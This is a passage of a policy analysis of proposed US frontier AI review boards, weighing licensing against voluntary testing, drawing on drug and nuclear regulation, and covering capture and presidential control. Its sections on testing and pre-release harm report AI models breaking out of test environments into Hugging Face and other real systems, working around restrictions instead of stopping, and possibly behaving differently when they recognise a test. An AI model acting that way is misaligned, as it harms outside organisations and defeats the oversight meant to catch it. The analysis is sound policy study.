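A law on reporting cyberattacks shows how this can happen. Congress passed it in 2022 and gave CISA three and a half years to complete the rules. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that there was still no settled definition of an incident companies must report. A frontier AI law would need a similar definition for a much newer kind of incident.

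The institute's main warning was that if Congress overrode state laws before federal tests were ready, companies might spend years under neither the old rules nor working new ones. A law can abolish state rules immediately, but the tests will take time to write because researchers don't yet have an agreed way to measure some dangers, such as loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. The institute was writing about OpenAI's proposal, but the July bill carries the same risk because it also overrides state laws. A bill could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was ready.

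Even a rule that starts on time can become outdated. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations this year would take 10^26 next year and 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. The Under Secretary would have to review the bill's computing threshold at least every two years but could only raise it, so the law would miss more and more models as capable as Alder-3.

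Congress can leave the technical details out of regulations. The July bill does this by having each verification organization propose its own tests and explain how it will keep them current. The Under Secretary must revoke an organization's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Writing about the June draft, the Office of Representative Trahan (2026) argued that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can change a test without inviting public comments. But officials must judge whether every part of an organization's plan is adequate, so the plans can't improve faster than the government's experts can assess them.

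Statutes are even slower to change. The July bill's text is dated 22 July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that by 24 August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add a section on containing models, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. If the bill had passed in July, adding that section would have required a second act of Congress.

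Voluntary review largely avoids this problem because testers can change a test whenever they need to, which is its clearest advantage over a board. But the testers still lack good methods for measuring loss of control. Their agreements are also private, so CAISI and a developer can settle on a weak test without anyone else knowing, whereas notice and comment lets outsiders object and forces officials to give reasons.

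### Why regulators may become too cautious

Suppose an official has to decide whether to approve a model that would bring $1 billion in benefits but carries a 0.1 percent chance of enabling a $100 billion attack. The expected harm is $100 million, so releasing the model is worthwhile. But if the official approves it and the attack happens, there will be hearings, and everyone will know who signed the approval. If he asks for another three months of tests, nobody will be able to name the people the model would have helped. So he has a personal reason to ask for the tests even when they are a bad idea.

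Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power as an example of this incentive's effects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license every commercial reactor in the United States and bills companies for its reviewers' time. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing its first application. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in August 2020. It then had to complete a formal rule to certify the design, which it did in January 2023.

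Much of that $500 million went to engineering that any careful company would have done. Even so, costs this high would transform the AI industry if they applied to every model. A developer that released four models a year would spend $6 billion on applications in three years, more than half the $10 billion in AI spending that defines a very large developer in the July bill.

Licensing is only part of why American reactors take so long and cost so much. The owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it four years later, in February 2012. Finishing both reactors took about twelve more years, during which the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late, and their cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

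Researchers disagree about how much regulation contributed to the nuclear industry's long rise in costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (Joule, 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Defenders of the NRC can point to poor management and designs that changed from plant to plant. Its critics reply that some of the supervision existed because of the rules, and that workers have to rebuild what they have finished when a rule changes halfway through construction.

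In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the cost of building nuclear reactors in several countries. Costs rose sharply for American reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but fell over the following decades in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. Other researchers have questioned some of the data. If the comparison is roughly right, licensing doesn't have to make reactors unaffordable, but frequent changes to rules and designs may. This suggests that an AI review board should settle its requirements before Alder starts its final tests and change them during a review only for a serious new danger.

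Agencies' responsibilities can also grow, though not always because officials want more power. In 1971 a federal court ordered the NRC's predecessor to examine the environmental effects of nuclear plants much more thoroughly under a new federal law. CAISI's work has grown even though it has no licensing power. By December 2025 it had seventeen assignments under the AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, and Congress had never formally authorized CAISI.

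It is hard to stop a regulator's powers from growing without also letting its rules become outdated. The July bill lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, which keeps them from gradually extending their control to small developers but also lets efficient new models escape review. Congress could let officials lower the threshold temporarily and require its own approval to make the change permanent.

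Voluntary review can also be too cautious. The officials who pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 would have faced the same blame if they had done nothing and an attack had followed. But a cautious tester has less power under voluntary review. If CAISI asks for three more months, the developer can refuse, unless the White House supports the request. The developer, however, is biased toward too little caution, because it bears only part of the harm.

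Congress has tried to correct the NRC's incentives. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The July FRONTIER bill would require verification organizations to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Congress could go further and require a board to publish an estimate of the benefits lost to each delay, so that officials would have to answer for good models they held back as well as for dangerous ones they approved.

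## Whether review before release would catch the danger

Even a fast, well-staffed board would waste money if its tests couldn't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Castro argued in May that pre-approval would slow innovation without making AI safer. Whether he is right about safety depends on what testers can measure and how much of the harm a review at release could prevent.

### What drug approval rests on

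The FDA approves a drug for a stated use based on trials with an endpoint, the result that the company and the agency agree in advance to judge the drug by. For a blood-pressure drug, the company might randomly assign 1,000 patients to the drug or a placebo and compare their blood pressure after 12 weeks. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The company also can't measure fifty things and report only the one that came out well, since it has to name the endpoint beforehand.

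| | Blood-pressure drug | Alder-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Lowering blood pressure in adults | Almost anything a customer asks for |
| Trial | On patients like those who will take the drug | By testers, who may be less skilled or patient than real attackers |
| Endpoint | Blood pressure after 12 weeks | Usable scores for hacking, but no agreed measure for loss of control |

General-purpose AI models are harder to review before release than AI built for a single task. By May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models. A program that looks for broken bones in X-rays does one task, and doctors can check its answers.

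A model's score on a hacking exercise is a stand-in for what criminals would do with the model, and it could overstate or understate the danger. Stand-in measures can mislead even in medicine. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when a later trial counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two such drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

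Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether approval would suit frontier models. By approval they meant a government licence that requires a minimum of experiments. They found several problems. The product is hard to define because the same weights can be used in many applications. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms. Harm can spread from one user or system to others, and several companies may share the work of building, adapting and running a model. They were criticising a simple copy of the FDA, and they expected better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to ease some of these problems.

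*Certified Safe* is more favourable to approval, but it too recommends groundwork before governments apply it to frontier models. For loss of control, much of that groundwork is still missing two years later. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Although she works at METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, Cotra thinks more auditing should wait. In her view, companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence.

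Supporters of approval can answer that drug law helped create the evidence it relies on. Congress demanded controlled trials in 1962, and the FDA didn't define them in detail until 1970. A board that could refuse a release would give developers a strong reason to pay for better tests. But medical researchers had been running randomized trials since the 1940s, so the law spread a method that already worked, whereas nobody has such a method for testing AI models for loss of control.

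### Proving danger is easier than proving safety

If Alder-3 breaks into a well-defended test network once, the board knows that it can, but twelve failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't. A model with a 22 percent chance of success on each attempt would still fail all twelve about one time in twenty.

To be 95 percent confident that a model's chance of success is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need to see it fail about 3,000 times in a row. At $168 a run, a typical cost in a recent British test, that would cost about $500,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. But the result would hold only for that network and that way of instructing the model. A drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect gives the same assurance, and its result carries over to later patients because they resemble the ones in the trial. The model's test result doesn't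 carry over to attackers in the same way, because they keep searching for a method that works rather than choosing methods at random.

Testers may also run out of hard enough tasks. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tried the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set a limit from these tasks alone. METR still judged the model to be roughly an ordinary step forward, partly because of information that Anthropic supplied.

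A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden abilities. Car regulators had a similar problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. University researchers found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads. AI testers can similarly read records of a model's real work, but by then any bad behaviour has already happened.

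A board can, however, treat a danger it can't rule out as real and demand safeguards to match, without waiting for proof of safety. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its safety framework reserves the "Critical" rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule out that level, so it expanded its testing of safeguards.

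### Detecting a jump in hacking ability

The best evidence that testers can recognize a much more dangerous model comes from Britain. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and securing. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

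The difference is too large to be due to chance, and the change was quick. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

The test network in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to break into. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the paper warns that the results don't reflect public use. They show what someone might do with the models after getting past their safeguards.

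Irregular, a private evaluator, found a smaller jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate at finding unknown flaws in real systems rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that people are poor at predicting what a model will find difficult. A board that based its threshold on a single test could easily set it too high or too low.

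The Zero Energy test network may already be too easy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. When two models both succeed every time, testers can still compare them by time and cost, but not by success rate. The typical successful run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the next model is much better again, testers will probably need a new network, and AISI took five months to build this one.

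OpenAI recognized the danger in this case, giving GPT-6.2 Astra its Critical rating when it launched the model, about two weeks before AISI published. It presumably released the model because it was confident in the safeguards, so a board would also have needed a test of those, like the one British experts tried to complete on GPT-5.5 in the spring.

### What METR could not rule out

Testers are much less able to assess misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR gave its opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

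METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

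The review was fairly light because METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. Deeper access might have raised or lowered METR's confidence.

A model's limited ability is a good reason not to worry about that model, but it gives little reassurance about its successors. If a board had asked METR about Anthropic's July models, METR would have answered something like "probably safe for now". A law that required proof of alignment would have blocked those models and probably every other frontier model too. A law that accepted limited ability as a reason to approve would have let them through, but the board would have faced a harder decision with each more capable model.

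METR had much more access for two November reports on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers can't easily check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

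A board with legal access could use such evidence without publishing it. That would improve its decisions somewhat, but METR noted that even the people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### Harm before release

Some of the best-documented harm of 2026 came from models that no customer had yet used, so a board that waited for finished models would not yet have had anything to review. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were pre-release models. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that the break-in happened while OpenAI was testing what the models could do.

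However, someone watching OpenAI's tests as they ran could have seen more than a reviewer who arrived at the end. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before the incident, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back through an unauthorized message board, which reappeared after a wipe.

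Anthropic's models also entered real systems during tests. One was an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A review tied to release might never cover a model its developer does not plan to sell. Official testers have had accidents too. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

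Everyday internal use also carries risks. On 9 October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

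The SAFE AI Act draft partly addresses this by requiring tests before a developer's own staff use a model. Anthropic says it already does its own review at that stage. Such a review might keep a badly behaved model away from a company's systems, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Compulsory testing with safeguards off could lead to more accidents because there would be more tests. A law could reduce that risk by requiring, for example, that testers confirm the model is cut off from the internet and that a person can halt the run. All these accidents happened without an approval regime, so they are evidence against careless testing, whether compulsory or voluntary.

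### Auditing the developer

A continuing auditor examines how a company trains, tests and uses its models throughout the year, instead of judging each model at release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a short pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March and examined the risks from AI agents inside the four companies. The pilot ended four months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show whether a permanent auditor would have noticed OpenAI's warning signs.

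Preparing for an audit can uncover problems before the auditor has read anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, and disclosed them. In August, staff assembling material for METR came across records the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

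That episode shows a weakness in incident-reporting laws. The deadline normally starts when a company learns of an incident, and Anthropic took seven months to learn of this one, so a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. A useful law would also require developers to keep records of what their models do and to search those records regularly.

Incident reports would help officials decide when to intervene and let testers design exercises around things that have gone wrong. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had been observed to do. Much of that information now comes from developers that chose to disclose it.

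### Models that change after approval

The results of the October tests may no longer hold if Alder connects Alder-3 to new tools in November, or if users discover a better way to instruct it. A board can require new tests after the changes it hears about, but it needs incident reports and the power to issue a stop order to handle dangers that users discover. Voluntary testers have the same difficulty and can't issue a stop order.

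Requiring approval for repairs could also delay them. OpenAI fixed the flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. If a board had taken two weeks to approve the new version, customers would have been exposed for those two weeks. A partial solution is to approve planned changes in advance, as American law has let the FDA do for medical devices since the end of 2022. The FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Alder's plan might let it tighten filters at any time but require a new application to add a tool.

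### Models from abroad

American companies large and small are adopting Chinese models that anyone can download, according to a 20 November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, which The Record covered. The report's examples include Airbnb and DoorDash. A Chinese developer doesn't need permission from Washington to publish a model, and it may have no American business that a board could fine.

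In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the most advanced models in hacking by 6 to 10 months. A later comparison found smaller gaps, but it only covered progress up to February 2026, before the largest recent jumps, and AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match those jumps.

A law could still apply to American companies that host such a model, sell access to it or build it into their products, but it could do little about a criminal with a downloaded copy. Voluntary review has the same weakness, although testers can examine a public model without anyone's consent. CAISI tested several DeepSeek models in 2025 and reported that the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Customers can use such warnings when choosing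 a model.

Strict approval could increase total harm by pushing customers towards unreviewed models. Suppose approval cuts the harm per customer by 20 percent, but 5 percent of customers switch to a foreign model that causes five times the original harm per customer. Total harm is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.01 times what it was before, so the switching cancels the benefit. A quick review that rarely refuses a model would cause much less switching than a slow one.

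### What a power to refuse would add

Voluntary testers and a board would use much the same tests, so poor tests alone are not a reason to prefer voluntary review. The board makes a difference when the tests find a danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway.

Imperfect tests can still be useful. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and the tests flag 80 percent of those but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. The board refuses 8 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones. Of the 83 it approves, 2 are dangerous, so the share of released models that are dangerous falls from 10 percent to 2.4 percent. On these figures, Castro's claim that approval would not improve safety is wrong, unless developers would have held back the same models anyway. If they would have held back 6 of the 8, the board stops only 2 more of the 10 dangerous models.

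The drawback is that the tests also flag the 9 harmless models. Under voluntary review, a developer that thinks a test result is mistaken can release the model anyway, which saves good models but also lets out some bad ones. If release requires approval, the developer has to persuade the board first. A stop order would lead to fewer false refusals if officials had to produce evidence of danger, because current tests are much better at showing danger than safety. But a dangerous model could then be released because the evidence against it was thin.

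Official approval may also reassure people more than it should. Newsom raised a similar worry when he vetoed SB 1047. A hospital might relax its own precautions because a board had cleared Alder-3, even if the board had tested only for hacking and biological weapons. The board could reduce this risk by publishing what it had not tested. Congress could also make clear that approval doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court similarly held that the FDA's approval of a drug's label did not shield the manufacturer from a patient's claim that the warnings were inadequate.

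## Who would control the reviewer

A board with good tests and plenty of staff could still fail if the wrong people controlled it. One danger is capture, in which the companies a regulator oversees end up steering it. Another is political control, in which officials use its decisions to reward allies or punish critics.

If Alder captured the board, the board might adopt a hacking test that Alder's engineers had designed and that Alder-3 was sure to pass. If the president controlled it, the board might hold Alder-3 back for months because Alder's chief executive had criticised him, but approve Birch's equally risky model in a week. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because keeping companies out usually means giving officials more say, and keeping politicians out often means relying on private bodies that the companies pay for.

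### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things for companies that they can't do alone, such as keeping out competitors. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

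Companies can win such favours because a few of them gain a lot while everyone else loses a little. If a weak safety test would be worth $200 million to each of five developers, each has good reason to hire lobbyists. If the test adds risk that costs the public $1 billion, that is about $8 for each of 130 million American households, and hardly anyone would fight over $8. The theory predicts that leading developers will want a board that is easy on them and hard on newcomers.

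A regulator can also come to depend on companies that know more than it does. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how the technical and legal vocabularies behind AI rules often don't match, which makes it hard for regulators to challenge a company's assessment of itself. Abdu and Jacobs point out that companies that build AI also help design and market the evaluations governments use to oversee it.

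Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a FINRA-style body should consult the leading developers on its tests and only "eventually" create secret ones of its own. The blog post *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* objected that a company that helps design the early tests has influenced the result before anyone examines its model. CAISI's testers also rely on developers' help in its voluntary testing, so keeping review voluntary doesn't avoid this problem.

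### What developers asked for in 2026

The large developers disagree about what they want. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five companies:

| Company | What it has asked for | Could officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency to test frontier models, with outside assessors assigned at random | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
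| Microsoft, in 2023 | A regulator that licenses models and the data centres that train them | Yes |
| OpenAI | A stronger CAISI as the central testing body, and independent audits | It doesn't address this |
| Google | An industry-funded body to which developers certify their own models before a major release | Not at their own discretion |
| Meta | Access for officials to partly trained models, with help from company staff | No |

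A company's public position may also differ from what it seeks in private. For example, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act by mid-September. Sixteen months earlier, in the Senate, Altman had attacked prior approval.

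The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke to President Trump by phone in the week of 17 August about a proposed national regulator. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg had objected to the plan. Another person familiar with the conversation said that Trump had made the call, and that Zuckerberg hadn't asked him to drop the plan, only to choose appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach.

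Even this milder request fits capture theory well. A company that can influence who sits on a board has less need to block its creation. The company would also be using political control to get what it wanted, so the dangers of capture and political control can reinforce each other.

At the time, the White House was choosing between the FINRA-style body and the voluntary film-style ratings that David Sacks preferred. Sacks compared a government regulator to a motor vehicle office where models would queue for inspection, according to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (The Next Web), saw a pattern of binding review mechanisms becoming voluntary after officials hear from industry. According to the headline, this had happened to every binding review Washington had proposed.

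Some of the record supports this. Hassett's talk in May of FDA-style approval led only to a voluntary framework in June, and Trump's later idea of a safety board led only to a task force without statutory power.

But "every" is wrong. When the article appeared on 4 September, Congress already had the July FRONTIER bill, which included a power to take down a model, and members proposed MONITOR and SAFE afterwards. The order that Trump refused to sign in May had ruled out mandatory licensing, so the lobbying weakened a plan that was already voluntary. The White House commitments of 2023, which *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* treats as part of a similar pattern, were also voluntary. It is also hard to know how much the lobbying mattered, because this administration disliked regulation before the lobbying began. Still, Congress has not yet passed any of the binding proposals.

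### Does licensing serve the largest companies?

Whether a large developer supports licensing may depend on whether it is ahead. People often argue that large developers support licensing to keep out competitors, and a developer in the lead may gain from such a barrier. One trying to catch up may care more about releasing its next model quickly, which may be why Meta doesn't support licensing even though it can afford the lawyers and the tests. Zuckerberg has argued that if releases were delayed by even a month, the United States could lose its lead over China.

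The split among companies is therefore evidence against the simple version of the claim, but it doesn't show that a board would be safe from capture. Companies that opposed the board would still try to influence it once it existed. Each company has also asked for a kind of oversight it could easily accept. Microsoft, for example, already runs enormous data centres, so a data-centre licence would be a smaller obstacle for it than for a newcomer.

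Stigler's theory becomes untestable if critics treat a company's support for a board as proof that it wants to exclude rivals, and its opposition as proof that it wants no rules. A more useful test is whether each rule burdens newcomers without making anyone safer. The July FRONTIER bill does fairly well on this test because its heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers. Google's suggestion that established audit firms do the auditing does worse because it could shut out small specialists such as METR.

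### Political control after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress's standard way of keeping a regulator at a distance from the president used to be to create a commission, give its members fixed terms, and let the president fire them only for a good reason. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, served seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

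In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic FTC members, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on firing FTC members was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to him, and they don't really do so unless he can fire them. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC members.

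The ruling dealt only with the FTC, but its reasoning would probably apply to an AI board too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated an agency as exercising executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. A board that blocked Alder from releasing Alder-3 would be doing that. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted the dissenting justices' warning that presidents could now fire the heads of many other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without cause.

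The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Trump could not remove a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, while her lawsuit continued. Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* explains that the majority relied on a tradition of protecting monetary policy from politics that goes back to the first national banks. An AI board would have no such history to support its independence.

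Stavros Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, concludes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that any federal AI regulator would ultimately be controlled by an official whom the president can fire at will. He slightly overstates the Supreme Court's ruling when he writes that every agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, because the Court left the status of some bodies open. But he is very likely right about a board with power to refuse releases.

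The president wouldn't necessarily decide every case, because the board's members would still have to obey the statute and a court could reject a decision that lacked good reasons. *Slaughter* also doesn't make the current bills much worse. SAFE and the July FRONTIER bill would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model, and any president could already fire the Secretary. The ruling mainly removes a more independent option that Congress might have chosen.

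The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can still use voting rules. Suppose a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. The president's allies couldn't act alone, but he could still paralyse the board by firing the other two members and leaving their seats empty. No new model could then be released if the law required the board's approval, and no dangerous model could be stopped if the law relied on the board to issue stop orders.

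Some people will prefer presidential control. If a model's release could put thousands of lives at risk, voters may want an elected person to take the blame for a bad decision. The Court gave much the same reason for letting presidents fire officials. Others may prefer to rely on state regulators, whom the president can't dismiss, though they would usually lack the classified knowledge needed for some tests.

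### Gadinis's alternative

Gadinis wants to put standards for AI in private hands, following the history of international accounting rules:

1. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write common standards. For about 25 years it was, as he puts it, a club.
2. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board separated itself from the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control.
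3. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who could join the board, but no power over the standards themselves.
4. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards. The United States has its own private board, which works in a similar way.

For AI, an independent board would set standards for frontier developers, and outside auditors would check that developers met them. A standard might require Alder to have people outside the product team attack Alder-3's safeguards for a set number of hours, and to record who accepted any remaining weakness. An auditor would then examine the records. The president couldn't fire the board's members, because they wouldn't work for the government.

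Gadinis argues that developers already do much of this work themselves, with safety frameworks, published reports and outside tests, but lack someone independent to confirm that they followed the process. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* supports that view. The group, which tracks developers' safety policies, found that developers seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. It added that the companies write the standards they are judged by.

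The proposal is attractive, but an auditor who found that Alder had skipped a test could only report it, whereas a review board could stop the release. According to the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, accounting standards matter in the United States because the law requires public companies to file audited accounts and the SEC recognises the private board's standards. An AI standard would need similar backing, and the officials who enforced it would probably answer to the president.

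Politicians can also put pressure on a private board. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, threatened to stop foreign companies from using the international accounting rules in their American filings unless the foundation behind the rules changed its approach to climate and sustainability, according to Governance Intelligence's *The week in GRC* (2025). Treasury Today reported that he accused the foundation's sustainability board of pursuing "political and social agendas". He couldn't fire anyone at the foundation, but a regulator that can stop recognizing a set of rules has a good deal of influence over the people who write them.

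Accountants also had a clearer subject. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) contrasts their established principles with AI concepts such as fairness and explainability, for which even researchers have no settled definitions. Loss of control would be at least as hard to write into a standard, because testers still lack a reliable measure of it. Some firms that check AI systems also work as consultants, according to the post, so an AI auditor might hope to win consulting work from the company it is judging.

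Auditors also have an incentive to please the developers who choose and pay them, a related problem that the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises about private verification. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. In response, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic suggests, would remove much of the incentive to please the client.

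In a later article in *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026) acknowledged that monitoring is the hardest part because companies often hide their failures. He listed the scandals at Equity Funding, Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX, where insiders knew of trouble long before outsiders did. All four companies had outside auditors. His examples support independent checks, but they also show that a written standard and an auditor are not enough if the auditor can't or won't find what the company is hiding.

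### Three reviewers close to industry

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and about 630,000 people, and its board includes representatives of those firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that public members must outnumber industry members, but critics still worry about the public members' conflicts of interest. It also warns that industry funding could repeat the failure of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate their investments, and many top-rated investments turned out to be worth very little.

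FINRA's worst failures were missed frauds. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its predecessor had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed. But government regulators also missed or mishandled warnings about Stanford, so industry funding was probably not the only reason for the failure.

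FINRA is a weaker model for reviewing AI than its supporters suggest. It hardly takes part in approving new investment products, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026). It mostly supervises the firms and people who sell them. Only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to bodies like FINRA, according to Fortune (2026), so an AI body under any other department would probably need a new law.

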